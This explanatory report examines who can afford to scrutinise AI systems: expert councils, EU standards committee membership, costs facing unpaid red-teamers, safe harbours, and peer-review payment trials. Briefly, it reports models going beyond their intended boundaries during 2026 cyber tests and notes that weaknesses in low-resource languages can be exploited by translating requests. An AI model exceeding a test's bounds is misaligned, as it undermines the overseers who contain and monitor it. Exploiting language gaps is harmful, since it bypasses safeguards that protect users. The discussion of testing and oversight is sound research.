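Developers also appoint advisers but publish less about the terms. OpenAI named eight members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, most of them researchers in psychology, psychiatry or young people's use of technology. It did not say in the announcement whether members would be paid or could publish their advice.

OpenAI gave one example of the council members' influence, saying it had earlier consulted many of them about parental controls, including the wording of the message a parent gets when a teenager may be in distress. This is some evidence that their advice affected a product, but it comes from the company, and choosing the words of a message is easier than persuading a company not to launch something. OpenAI also said it remains responsible for its own decisions, so the council can advise but not veto.

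The Global Physician Network does more hands-on work. OpenAI described it in the same month as a pool of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 had helped with the company's mental health research, for example by writing ideal answers to difficult messages and rating the answers of different models. Unlike many advisers, they saw actual model output. But those who wrote ideal answers were helping to build the chatbot, so their ratings are a less independent check on it.

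A company can also dissolve its panel. In 2019, employees objected to a member of Google's new outside council on AI ethics, and Google cancelled the council just over a week after announcing it, before it could give any advice. The UN and EU panels have fixed terms, and the EU must publish its panel's opinions unless they contain confidential information.

### The European standards committee

The AI Act sets out general requirements, and technical standards will fill in the details. Most of this work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee's standards are meant primarily to support EU legislation and policy. They matter because a company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements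 the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

Experts generally join JTC 21 because an employer or funder is willing to pay for their time, whereas the panels select a fixed number of experts for their knowledge and independence. The committee's membership therefore reflects who has a reason to send people and can afford to do so. A large AI company has both the reason and the money. Its staff can follow several documents at once, and a clause that makes compliance cheaper may save the company many times what it pays them.

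The best-known count of the members comes from *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying. The group identified 143 members, and Euronews (2025) reported the main figures.

| Members of JTC 21 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia | About 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | About 13 | 9% |
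| Others | About 29 | 20% |

The numbers for academia, civil society and others are calculated from the percentages. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google had at least three and Amazon had two.

Corporate Europe Observatory apparently compiled the list itself, since it asked the European Commission (2025) whether official figures existed. The list may therefore omit people who don't advertise their membership. The categories are also rough, because a consultant may work for a technology company one month and a public authority the next. This means the combined 55% for companies and consultancies is not simply the technology industry's share. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since some members write the text while others rarely speak, and national standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes.

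These problems could shift the percentages, but probably not enough for civil society to outnumber companies. Companies alone had about four times as many members as civil society. Even if the count had missed 20 members, all from civil society, companies would still have 54 members to civil society's 33.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) concludes that large technology companies are in effect writing their own rules, and that they prefer light requirements that are difficult to enforce. Counting committee members can't establish that preference, which would require evidence of how particular clauses changed and who asked for the changes. There is also a practical case for having many company engineers on a technical committee, because they know how companies build and test these systems, and a standard has to be workable to protect anyone. This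 argument is weaker for standards on non-discrimination and other fundamental rights, where engineers have no special authority.

The Commission responded that civil society does take part, through the consumer group ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. It added that its own officials follow the work far more closely than usual. It did not dispute that companies have many more seats than these groups. ANEC and ETUC receive EU grants to represent consumers and workers in standard-setting, so their experts are not necessarily volunteers.

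Before CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, they hold a public enquiry on the draft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone affected in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. This makes the process more open than the membership figures suggest, but commenters react to a text that others have already framed, and committee members decide what to do with the comments. A new timetable also strictly limits the time for resolving comments, which probably favours organisations that can assign several people at once.

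The dispute has since reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission rather than the standards bodies because the Commission had asked those bodies to write the standards. The Ombudsman put the matter to the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the Commission sent a formal reply.

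### What paid staff change

An expert who can spare only a few hours a month needs someone else to do the rest of the work. A paid secretariat, which runs the panel day to day, can find relevant studies, summarise comments, prepare drafts and chase people who miss deadlines. The experts can then spend their time on judgements the staff are not qualified to make.

The AI Safety Report lists 14 secretariat staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat organised the recruitment of writers, convened the nominees, collected their comments and coordinated the edits. Another person helped check and format the citations, and a third copyedited the report. A nominee could therefore contribute usefully by reading a draft carefully and attending two meetings.

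The Code of Practice gives an idea of the hours involved. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take one person 118 hours, or about three working weeks. If support staff sorted them so that each submission went to only one of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, the average would fall to about nine hours per person, and the same volunteers could do the job alongside another one.

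But whoever sorts the material influences what the experts notice. A summary can make a serious objection look minor without anyone intending it, so the staff's independence can matter as much as the members'. The Code's chairs had to declare their interests, for example, but much of the support came from outside firms. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. It also reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were filing a complaint about conflicts of interest among the consultancies. An unpaid chair with no ties to industry offers less protection if a firm with industry clients prepares the summaries.

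A similar question applies to the UN panel's staff, although they are public officials. The UN's technology office coordinates them, and Tucker and colleagues argue for a firewall because that office has its own policy aims. The United Nations answers that the staff don't direct the scientific work and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. Both could be right, since staff can shape a report through the help they give without directing the work.

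In the EU, the AI Office is the scientific panel's client, runs its secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, and controls part of its access to evidence. If a rapporteur wants internal documents from a developer, at least 20 of the panel's 60 members must support the request, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may see them. The other members have to rely on what those colleagues can tell them, even if they are willing to spend more unpaid hours on the work.

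## Who can afford to take part?

Unpaid work favours people who can give up the time without losing much income. Most members of the expert panels have employers who keep paying them. Companies and consultancies hold more than half the seats on the European standards committee JTC 21, and they can treat attendance as part of someone's job. A tester without such an employer gives up earnings as well as time. Some testers also pay to use the model, wait weeks for a developer's approval, or risk losing the account they work with.

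### Forty hours of testing

Suppose an engineer, a professor, a doctoral student and a self-employed lawyer each spend 40 hours testing a model, the most that anyone on the GPT-4 red team reportedly worked. The fee used for comparison is about $100 an hour, the rate Murgia reported for that team. The engineer earns $195,000 a year, the most that UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders. The other figures are illustrative round numbers: the professor earns $120,000 a year, the doctoral student has a stipend of $35,000, the lawyer bills clients $200 an hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

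| Tester | Value of 40 hours | Who bears the cost if the work is unpaid | With a fee of $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried professor | $2,400 | The university, if the testing happens in working hours | Gains $4,000 on top of salary |
| Self-employed lawyer | $8,000 | The lawyer | Still loses $4,000 |
| Doctoral student | $700 | The student's funder, or the student if the thesis runs late | Gains $4,000, about six weeks' stipend |
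| Industry engineer | $3,900 | The employer if it agrees, otherwise the engineer, who uses a week's leave | Gets $4,000 for leave worth $3,900 |

Without a fee, the professor loses no money, only a week of research. The student's stipend also continues, but if it stops on a fixed date and the thesis is a week late, the student works that last week unpaid. The lawyer loses the most, assuming clients would have filled those hours. The engineer's situation depends on the employer, who may not want staff testing another company's product. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI offers lower salaries than the private sector, so a real engineer would probably lose more than the table shows.

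A flat fee changes who can take part. It makes the professor and the student better off and roughly compensates the engineer, but it covers only half the lawyer's loss. A lawyer in a country with lower prices might bill much less than $100 an hour, so the same fee could be a good reason to accept. Bounties help less, because someone who can't afford a week without income can't count on finding a flaw that qualifies.

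### Fees and waiting

Testers often have to pay to use the model. Developers limit how many questions people can ask a free chatbot, and serious testing usually means sending the same prompts many times through an API, a connection that lets a program query the model automatically. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) calls the expense "an inequitable barrier to entry for researchers". Running 1,000 prompts 100 times each, with answers of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), would produce 100 million tokens and cost $1,000 at $10 per million. A professor may have a grant for this, but the lawyer would add it to the $8,000.

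Of the six developers that Harrington and Vermeulen examined, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered researchers subsidised access. Researchers could also apply to the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot scheme that distributes donated computing and model credits, but only if they were based in the United States. OpenAI gave the scheme $1.25 million in credits for work that included safety and evaluations. Anthropic gave credits too, but not for research on model safety.

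In 2024 Anthropic reviewed applications for its programme about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. A salaried academic planning a study can tolerate that delay more easily than someone who has set aside a particular week between paid jobs. Some applicants waited much longer or never got an answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes, and adds that people without connections might not hear back.

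Testing before release has the opposite problem, because outsiders must start at short notice and finish fast. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An organisation with full-time testers can put other work aside for a few days, but a professor in the middle of term probably can't.

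Even a large budget does not guarantee access. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Developers can also give generous access to people they know. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic gave employee-level access to one named outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

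In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators much deeper access, naming METR and Redwood as examples, and OpenAI said it would do the same. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that neither company disclosed which evaluators it would work with or how many. A lesser-known group therefore can't tell whether it is worth preparing to apply.

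### Lost accounts and legal threats

A developer's monitoring system can fail to distinguish a safety tester from a criminal, because both try to get the model to produce things the company forbids. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or the image generator Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. One was an artist who had shown that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images. The company suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

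Suspensions seem rare. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the rates were quite low, and Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But a suspension would hurt some people more than others. Someone who tests chatbots as a hobby can switch to another company's product, whereas a doctoral student may need the account for every experiment in the thesis.

The legal risk is harder to judge. In the United States, a developer could try to sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans getting around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues give examples of legal pressure on researchers in ordinary computer security. In AI, they cite OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit from The New York Times, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research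 into its model amounted to hacking. A newspaper can pay lawyers to contest such a claim, and a professor may get help from the university, but someone working alone would have to find the money.

These risks also affect what people choose to test. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may pick milder attacks over dangerous ones, or study text because offensive images are more likely to cause trouble. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection and may have remembered the worst cases. But the discussions could also understate the problem, because they left out people who were too worried about the risks to start safety research.

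Testers can avoid suspension by using a model they can download and run on their own computers. By July 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had all released their leading models for download, according to the Future of Life Institute. But large models need powerful hardware, and the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, which far more people use.

### Who tested GPT-4

Murgia described the GPT-4 red team as largely based in the United States and Europe, and named 14 of its members. Nine worked in the US, two in Spain and one in the UK, while Roya Pakzad's nonprofit, Taraaz, was listed under both the US and Iran. The fourteenth, Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Ten of the 14 had a university or college affiliation. The 14 were those who spoke to the Financial Times, so the rest of the team may have been different. Because OpenAI paid most of those interviewed,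 the list can't show how unpaid work affects a team, but it does show that a fee isn't enough to make a team international if the company mostly invites people from its own part of the world.

Gollo and Pakzad reported problems that many of their colleagues could easily have missed. Gollo said the model gave biased answers when asked about particular groups, and at one point "acted like a white person talking to me". Pakzad asked the model about gender, race and religion, particularly head coverings, and even later versions produced stereotypes about marginalised communities. A tester who worked only in English could not have noticed that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

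A bigger team does not solve this if the added testers don't use the relevant language. Suppose a fault appears only in Farsi, and each tester who uses Farsi has a 10% chance of noticing it. If ten of them work independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Fifty testers who work only in English have no chance of finding it, however skilled they are or however long they spend.

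Language matters for security as well as accuracy. Longpre and colleagues cite outside researchers who found weaknesses in released models in languages with relatively little training data. Anyone who knew about such a weakness could exploit it by translating their requests, even if they didn't speak the language. English speakers can therefore be at risk from a flaw that no English-speaking tester would find.

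OpenAI did widen its recruitment. It told the OECD that the outside red-teamers for GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them. That is an improvement on what Murgia described, but the red-teamers may not have tested in every language they spoke, and with about 100 people in total, many languages may have had only one or two testers.

Government testing is also concentrated in a few places. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the international network of AI institutes. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The European Union and France are both members.

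### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues argue that researchers need protection beyond developers' access programmes, which draw on a limited range of people, have too little funding, and let a company favour researchers who share its values. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of their argument, adds that only a relatively small group, chosen by the companies, has legal authorisation to test released models for safety.

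They proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. The developer would not have the final say on what counts as good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would reinstate them after a mistaken suspension. To limit favouritism, it could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or offer a transparent appeal.

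The two commitments would cost developers little and remove some of the risk for testers, but neither includes any pay, so the lawyer in the example would still lose $8,000. A safe harbour also can't protect people from criminal charges, because governments decide whether to bring them. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy may not cover a tester who gets a model to produce illegal images.

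The 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors went further, calling for a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for those who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones, so a report to a single company can leave others unaware of it. Their proposed coordination centre would pass on each report and decide when to make it public. This would especially help people with little time, because they could fill in one form instead of tracking down contacts at several companies.

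Developers have taken up only parts of this. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The professor and the student would probably qualify under the second category, but it is less clear whether the lawyer would. In February 2025 Klyman and colleagues still judged that none of the seven developers they examined offered comprehensive protection, although more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it. OpenAI has since put another of the ideas into practice for the flaws covered by its safety bounty.

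The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) then published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, based on one for ordinary software that many companies already use. CyberScoop reported that it is meant to cover AI safety research as well as security. Developers can now adopt these terms, so the cost of drafting their own is no longer much of an excuse for not protecting testers. But the terms protect only people who test the systems of companies that have adopted them, and it is unclear how many major AI developers have.

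### Tighter security in 2026

Reporting a flaw may be getting easier, but the most dangerous kinds of testing are becoming more expensive. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners, UK AISI and the testing firm Irregular. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers isolate and monitor models, handle passwords and decide when to stop. It didn't mention what the review would mean for small groups.

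The UK AI Security Institute's response involved several of its teams, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. A group of five people, each costing $150,000 a year, would spend $125,000 on salaries if it had to stop work for two months.

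Monitoring is an ongoing expense. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least four full-time people. Software can do much of the watching, but somebody has to respond to the alerts. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to alert its own safety teams to worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models within 30 minutes. If developers asked the same of outside testers, a volunteer could run such tests only while awake and at the computer.

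Testers of unreleased models already needed good security. METR restricts which programs can run on staff computers, logs activity to look for intrusions, runs background checks on new staff and tests its security at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls. METR can spread these costs over a large budget and many tests. A group that wants to run one 40-hour test could spend more on security than on the testing.

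Charnock and colleagues suggest further safeguards for testers who get deeper access, including personnel screening and rooms where visitors read documents on the developer's premises. These are reasonable ways to protect valuable secrets, but a tester in Nairobi would also have to pay for travel and perhaps a visa application. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluators to disclose more about their methods, resources and checks. That would make results easier to trust, but the extra writing would take up a larger share of a volunteer's time than of a professional's.

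If only a few firms can meet the new requirements, developers will depend more on those firms. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved one firm. A single mistake in how that firm sets up its tests can therefore affect several developers at once. Stricter security should make such mistakes less likely, but it may also drive out the smaller testers who could provide an alternative.

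The tighter rules mainly concern cyber tests in which a model may have internet access or weakened safeguards. Checking a chatbot's Farsi for invented names requires neither, so developers could limit the damage by keeping the rules for that work light. Small groups can also use tools and guidance from larger ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that nonprofits around the world use UK AISI's testing tools, and Irregular is preparing a guide to running cyber tests securely. OpenAI's latest plans for outside assessment may help too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company expects different assessors to handle different parts according to their expertise, so a small group would not have to cover everything.

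### Skill and open entry

A small team of specialists can be better than a broad one. Andrew White's work on GPT-4 and chemical weapons depended on knowing which compounds were plausible, and a hundred people without chemistry training would probably have achieved less. A small group is also easier to vet, which matters when testers use a version of the model that refuses nothing. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have published the comparison needed to check it, in which specialists and a broader group test the same model for the same number of hours.

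There is a case for choosing experts by skill, which unpaid work doesn't do. Gollo and Pakzad were specialists in law and human rights. A developer that offers no money gets the experts who can afford to work unpaid, and they may not be the best ones.

Open calls can remove several barriers at once. For the DEF CON event in 2023, developers supplied special access that could handle heavy use and carried no risk of a ban for inappropriate prompts. Contestants worked on secure laptops provided for the event, so they needed no account, credits or security certificate of their own. They still had to get to Las Vegas, but anyone already there could take part at little cost.

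A developer can also advertise openly and then pay the people it selects, as OpenAI said it would when it invited applications for its Red Teaming Network. Ten more testers working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $40,000. If the developer chose them for languages nobody on the team used, they could look for faults the existing testers could not find.

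## What does unpaid peer review show about the quality of scrutiny?

In peer review, other researchers who know the subject check a paper before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. An editor sends the manuscript to two or three of them, and they list its faults and recommend whether to publish it. Journals rarely pay these reviewers. Researchers have studied peer review for decades, and a few trials have compared paid and unpaid reviewers at the same journal.

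### How much work reviewers donate

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers wrote 21.8 million reviews for journals in 2020 and spent 130.8 million hours on them. That is a year's work for about 65,000 people, at 2,000 hours each. They assumed three reviews for each of the 4.7 million articles that one large database listed for 2020, and two for each of another 3.8 million manuscripts that journals probably reviewed and rejected. The figure of six hours per review comes from surveys in which reviewers reported their own time, and people tend to overestimate how long they work.

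At typical academic salaries, US reviewers' time was worth about $1.5 billion, or about $415 for a six-hour review. Employers pay for most of this time, because universities generally expect their academics to review. But Aczel and colleagues knew of no university with an explicit policy on how many hours to spend, so a busy academic can easily cut reviewing short.

These figures are weak evidence of where reviewers live. Aczel and colleagues had no direct data on this, so they assumed that researchers in each country write the same share of reviews as of articles, which gives the United States 17%, China 14% and Britain 5%. They suspected that researchers in English-speaking countries do more than their share of reviewing. Editors also send a disproportionate share of review requests to senior researchers, partly because they already know them.

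The work is unevenly spread too. The average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, but Publons, a service that records reviews, lists some people with more than a thousand. At six hours each, a thousand reviews would take over 16 hours a day, all year. Those reviewers must be spending far less time on each manuscript, so the number of reviews is a poor guide to how carefully reviewers read the papers.

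### How many errors reviewers catch

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's care is to plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewer reports. Godlee and colleagues (1998) did this at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and about one in six found none.

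The trial mainly tested anonymity. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper and others didn't, and the researchers asked some to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses reviewers found, and group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection.

An average of two may understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of them recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. That was a sensible use of unpaid time, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. A review that stopped there would be less helpful to an AI developer that needed to know about every serious fault in a model to fix it.

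Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. The researchers prepared three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method, and sent them out one at a time over several months. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a medical trial divides its patients between treatments.

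After the first paper, the researchers gave some reviewers a day of face-to-face training and others a course to study on their own. Neither made much difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and also found no effect on the quality of reports, although results varied a lot between trials. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, whether or not they had been trained. Aczel and colleagues assumed six hours, but the BMJ reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and may have worked less hard than they would on a real manuscript.

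Using several reviewers helps, provided they don't all miss the same things. If each reviewer independently catches 29% of the major errors (2.58 out of nine), three together would catch 64% (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is probably lower because some errors are easier to see. Three reviewers may all notice the biased randomisation and all miss a subtler mistake in the statistics.

### How often reviewers agree

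Planted errors test whether reviewers notice known faults, but much of a reviewer's job is deciding whether the work is good enough. Organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested how consistently reviewers make that decision. In the first test, Cortes and Lawrence gave 170 of the 1,678 papers submitted in 2014 to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

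*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger version of the experiment from 2021. The conference relied on more than 9,000 unpaid committee members that year. The organisers copied a random 10% of submissions and sent each copy to different reviewers, who did not know about the experiment. The organisers could compare decisions on 882 papers.

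The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of these papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. So the reviews contained some information, but not much. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They were more consistent about weak papers, and a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

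Some of this disagreement is harmless. The organisers asked the senior committee members who had handled the disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them.

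The committees agreed even less about ethics than about which papers to accept. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review if they saw a problem such as a threat to privacy or a potentially harmful use. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Those three were 7% of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged. By comparison, both committees accepted 33% of the papers that at least one accepted.

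This matters for AI oversight because reviewers often have to judge what could cause harm as well as whether a calculation is right. If an outside reviewer raises no concerns about a model, another equally qualified reviewer might still have raised several, and a developer that consults only one expert on each subject would not find out.

The experiments at the BMJ and NeurIPS don't show that lack of pay makes reviewers careless. None included a paid group for comparison, so paid experts might have missed just as many errors or disagreed just as often.

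### What happens when journals pay

Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, tested paying reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine* between September 2023 and March 2024. In alternating two-week periods, the journal offered reviewers either $250 for a completed review or nothing. The trial was quasi-randomised, as the calendar rather than chance decided who was offered payment. It covered 715 invitations for 131 manuscripts.

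Offering payment had a small effect on whether people did the work. Reviewers accepted 53% of paid invitations and 48% of unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They completed a review for 50% of paid invitations and 42% of unpaid ones, which is slightly stronger evidence of an effect. Paid reviews arrived in a median of 11 days instead of 12. Reviews from both groups had a median quality score of 75 out of 100, but the editors scored only 205 of the 333 reviews, according to the trial's journal article, *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025).

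The journal owed $51,500 for the 206 reviews it received under the offer. At the unpaid completion rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews for free, so the offer produced roughly 31 extra reviews at over $1,600 each. Most of the payments went to people who would have reviewed anyway. Cotton and colleagues estimated that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

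An earlier trial had a larger effect on speed. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) offered reviewers at the Journal of Public Economics a $100 gift card for submitting a report within four weeks. As Cotton and colleagues note, the offer cut the median review time by eight days. It had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. The smaller payment may have sped up reviews more because late reviewers forfeited it.

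Biology Open, a British journal, also ties payment to a deadline and has made the most thorough changes. In *Fast & Fair peer review*, Gorelick and Clark (2025) describe a pilot in which the journal signed contracts with reviewers before it had any manuscripts for them. Some reviewers earned £220 per manuscript, while others got a retainer of £600 a quarter to review up to three manuscripts. The 20 manuscripts in the pilot took an average of 4.6 working days from submission to first decision, according to the journal's annual editorial, *Biology Open 2024*.

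Biology Open extended its paid peer review scheme in 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that reviewers accepted 67% of invitations under the scheme, compared with 23% under the conventional one. Of those who accepted, 98% completed the review, up from 87%. The average time to a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5, and editors gave fewer reviews a low score.

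Not all of this can be credited to the £220. Someone who has signed a contract to review quickly is more likely to accept a request than a stranger who gets an unexpected email, even if both are unpaid. The journal also refused to pay for late or poor reviews, and it used conventional review when nobody under contract had the right expertise. In *Biology Open 2025* (Gorelick, 2026), the editor-in-chief was also cautious about crediting the scheme with an increase in submissions, and pointed to other changes at the journal that might explain it.

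Gorelick was more confident about quality, arguing that a steady overall acceptance rate of 33% to 35% showed that the journal had not become less rigorous. But a journal could keep its acceptance rate constant and still get worse at telling good papers from bad. The two committees in the NeurIPS experiment accepted almost the same number of papers, 206 and 195, but chose very different ones.

The editors' scores are better evidence, but they have problems too. According to a critique of the pilot posted on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on new papers, the editors apparently knew which reviews belonged to the scheme. They also had only three scores to choose from, which makes small differences hard to detect.

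The PREreview critique also questions the pilot's cost. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts it at £50,000 to £60,000, of which the reviewers received £16,820. Staff and system development took most of the rest, and legal fees for the contracts came to £5,815. The critique puts this at more than £2,000 per manuscript, and estimates £500 to £1,000 once the scheme has run for longer. An AI safety institute that wants to pay individual experts should therefore budget for much more than their fees.

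The table separates the effects on willingness, speed and quality.

| Journal | Payment | Willingness to review | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Public Economics | $100 for a report within four weeks | Little or no change | Median eight days faster | Little or no change |
| Critical Care Medicine | $250 per completed review | Completed reviews for 50% of invitations, against 42% | Median 11 days, against 12 | No difference in editors' scores |
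| Biology Open, expanded scheme | £220 per manuscript for a good review on time | Accepted 67% of invitations, against 23% | Average 5.5 working days, against 37.7 | Fewer low scores from editors |

All three journals got their reviews sooner when they paid reviewers, though only by about a day at Critical Care Medicine. The trials don't give good evidence that paid reviewers find more errors, because none of them counted errors.

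### Does money drive out goodwill?

One objection to paying reviewers is that it could make their reviews worse. According to the theory of crowding out, people who work unpaid often do so because they feel a duty to their field or want to return a favour. Money can make them see the same task as a job and do only as much as the fee seems to justify. Payment therefore gives people a new reason to work but weakens the reasons they already had, and the work gets worse if the second effect is larger.

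*Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* (Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács, 2013) reports signs of this in a laboratory game with 136 students at the University of Brescia in Italy. One player, acting as an editor, received 10 units of money and chose how many to invest in another player, acting as an author. The researchers tripled the investment, and the author decided how much to give back. Since the players changed partners every round, a selfish author had no reason to return anything.

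In most versions of the game, a third player acted as the reviewer, who saw how the author had behaved in an earlier round and rated that behaviour as positive, neutral or negative. The editor saw the rating before investing. A strict reviewer could therefore warn editors about selfish authors and give authors a reason to behave better.

| How the reviewer was paid | Average investment by editors | Average return from authors |
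|---|---|---|
| No reviewer in the game | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Nothing | 5.07 | 6.87 |
| A fixed 10 units | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| The same as the editor earned | 5.21 | 6.42 |
| The same as the author earned | 4.50 | 4.75 |

Unpaid reviewers did much better than those on a fixed fee. They gave a positive rating only if authors returned about a third of the money they had, while reviewers on the fixed fee accepted a quarter or less. Reviewers who shared the editor's earnings did about as well overall as unpaid ones, but cooperation in their groups fell in the second half of the game, while it rose in the groups with unpaid reviewers.

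The students were not experts, and reviewing took no skill because they could see exactly how much an author had returned. The game therefore tested whether reviewers were strict, not whether they could find a hidden mistake. The fixed fee was also only 25 euro cents a round. People may treat a payment that small as a token, whereas $250 for a review is a substantial sum to many academics.

The journal trials don't show the fall in quality that Bravo and colleagues found. Payment did not make reviewers less willing to take part at any of the three journals, and editors did not rate the paid reviews as worse. After Chetty and colleagues stopped paying, the reviewers who had been paid were no slower than those who had worked to the same deadline unpaid, which suggests that the money had not permanently weakened their sense of duty.

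This is fairly good evidence that a modest payment from a journal does not seriously harm the quality of its reviews. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the trials were short and most reviewers still worked in a system that relied on goodwill. If every journal paid, academics might start refusing to review for those that paid less, and a trial that pays some reviewers for six months can't detect that.

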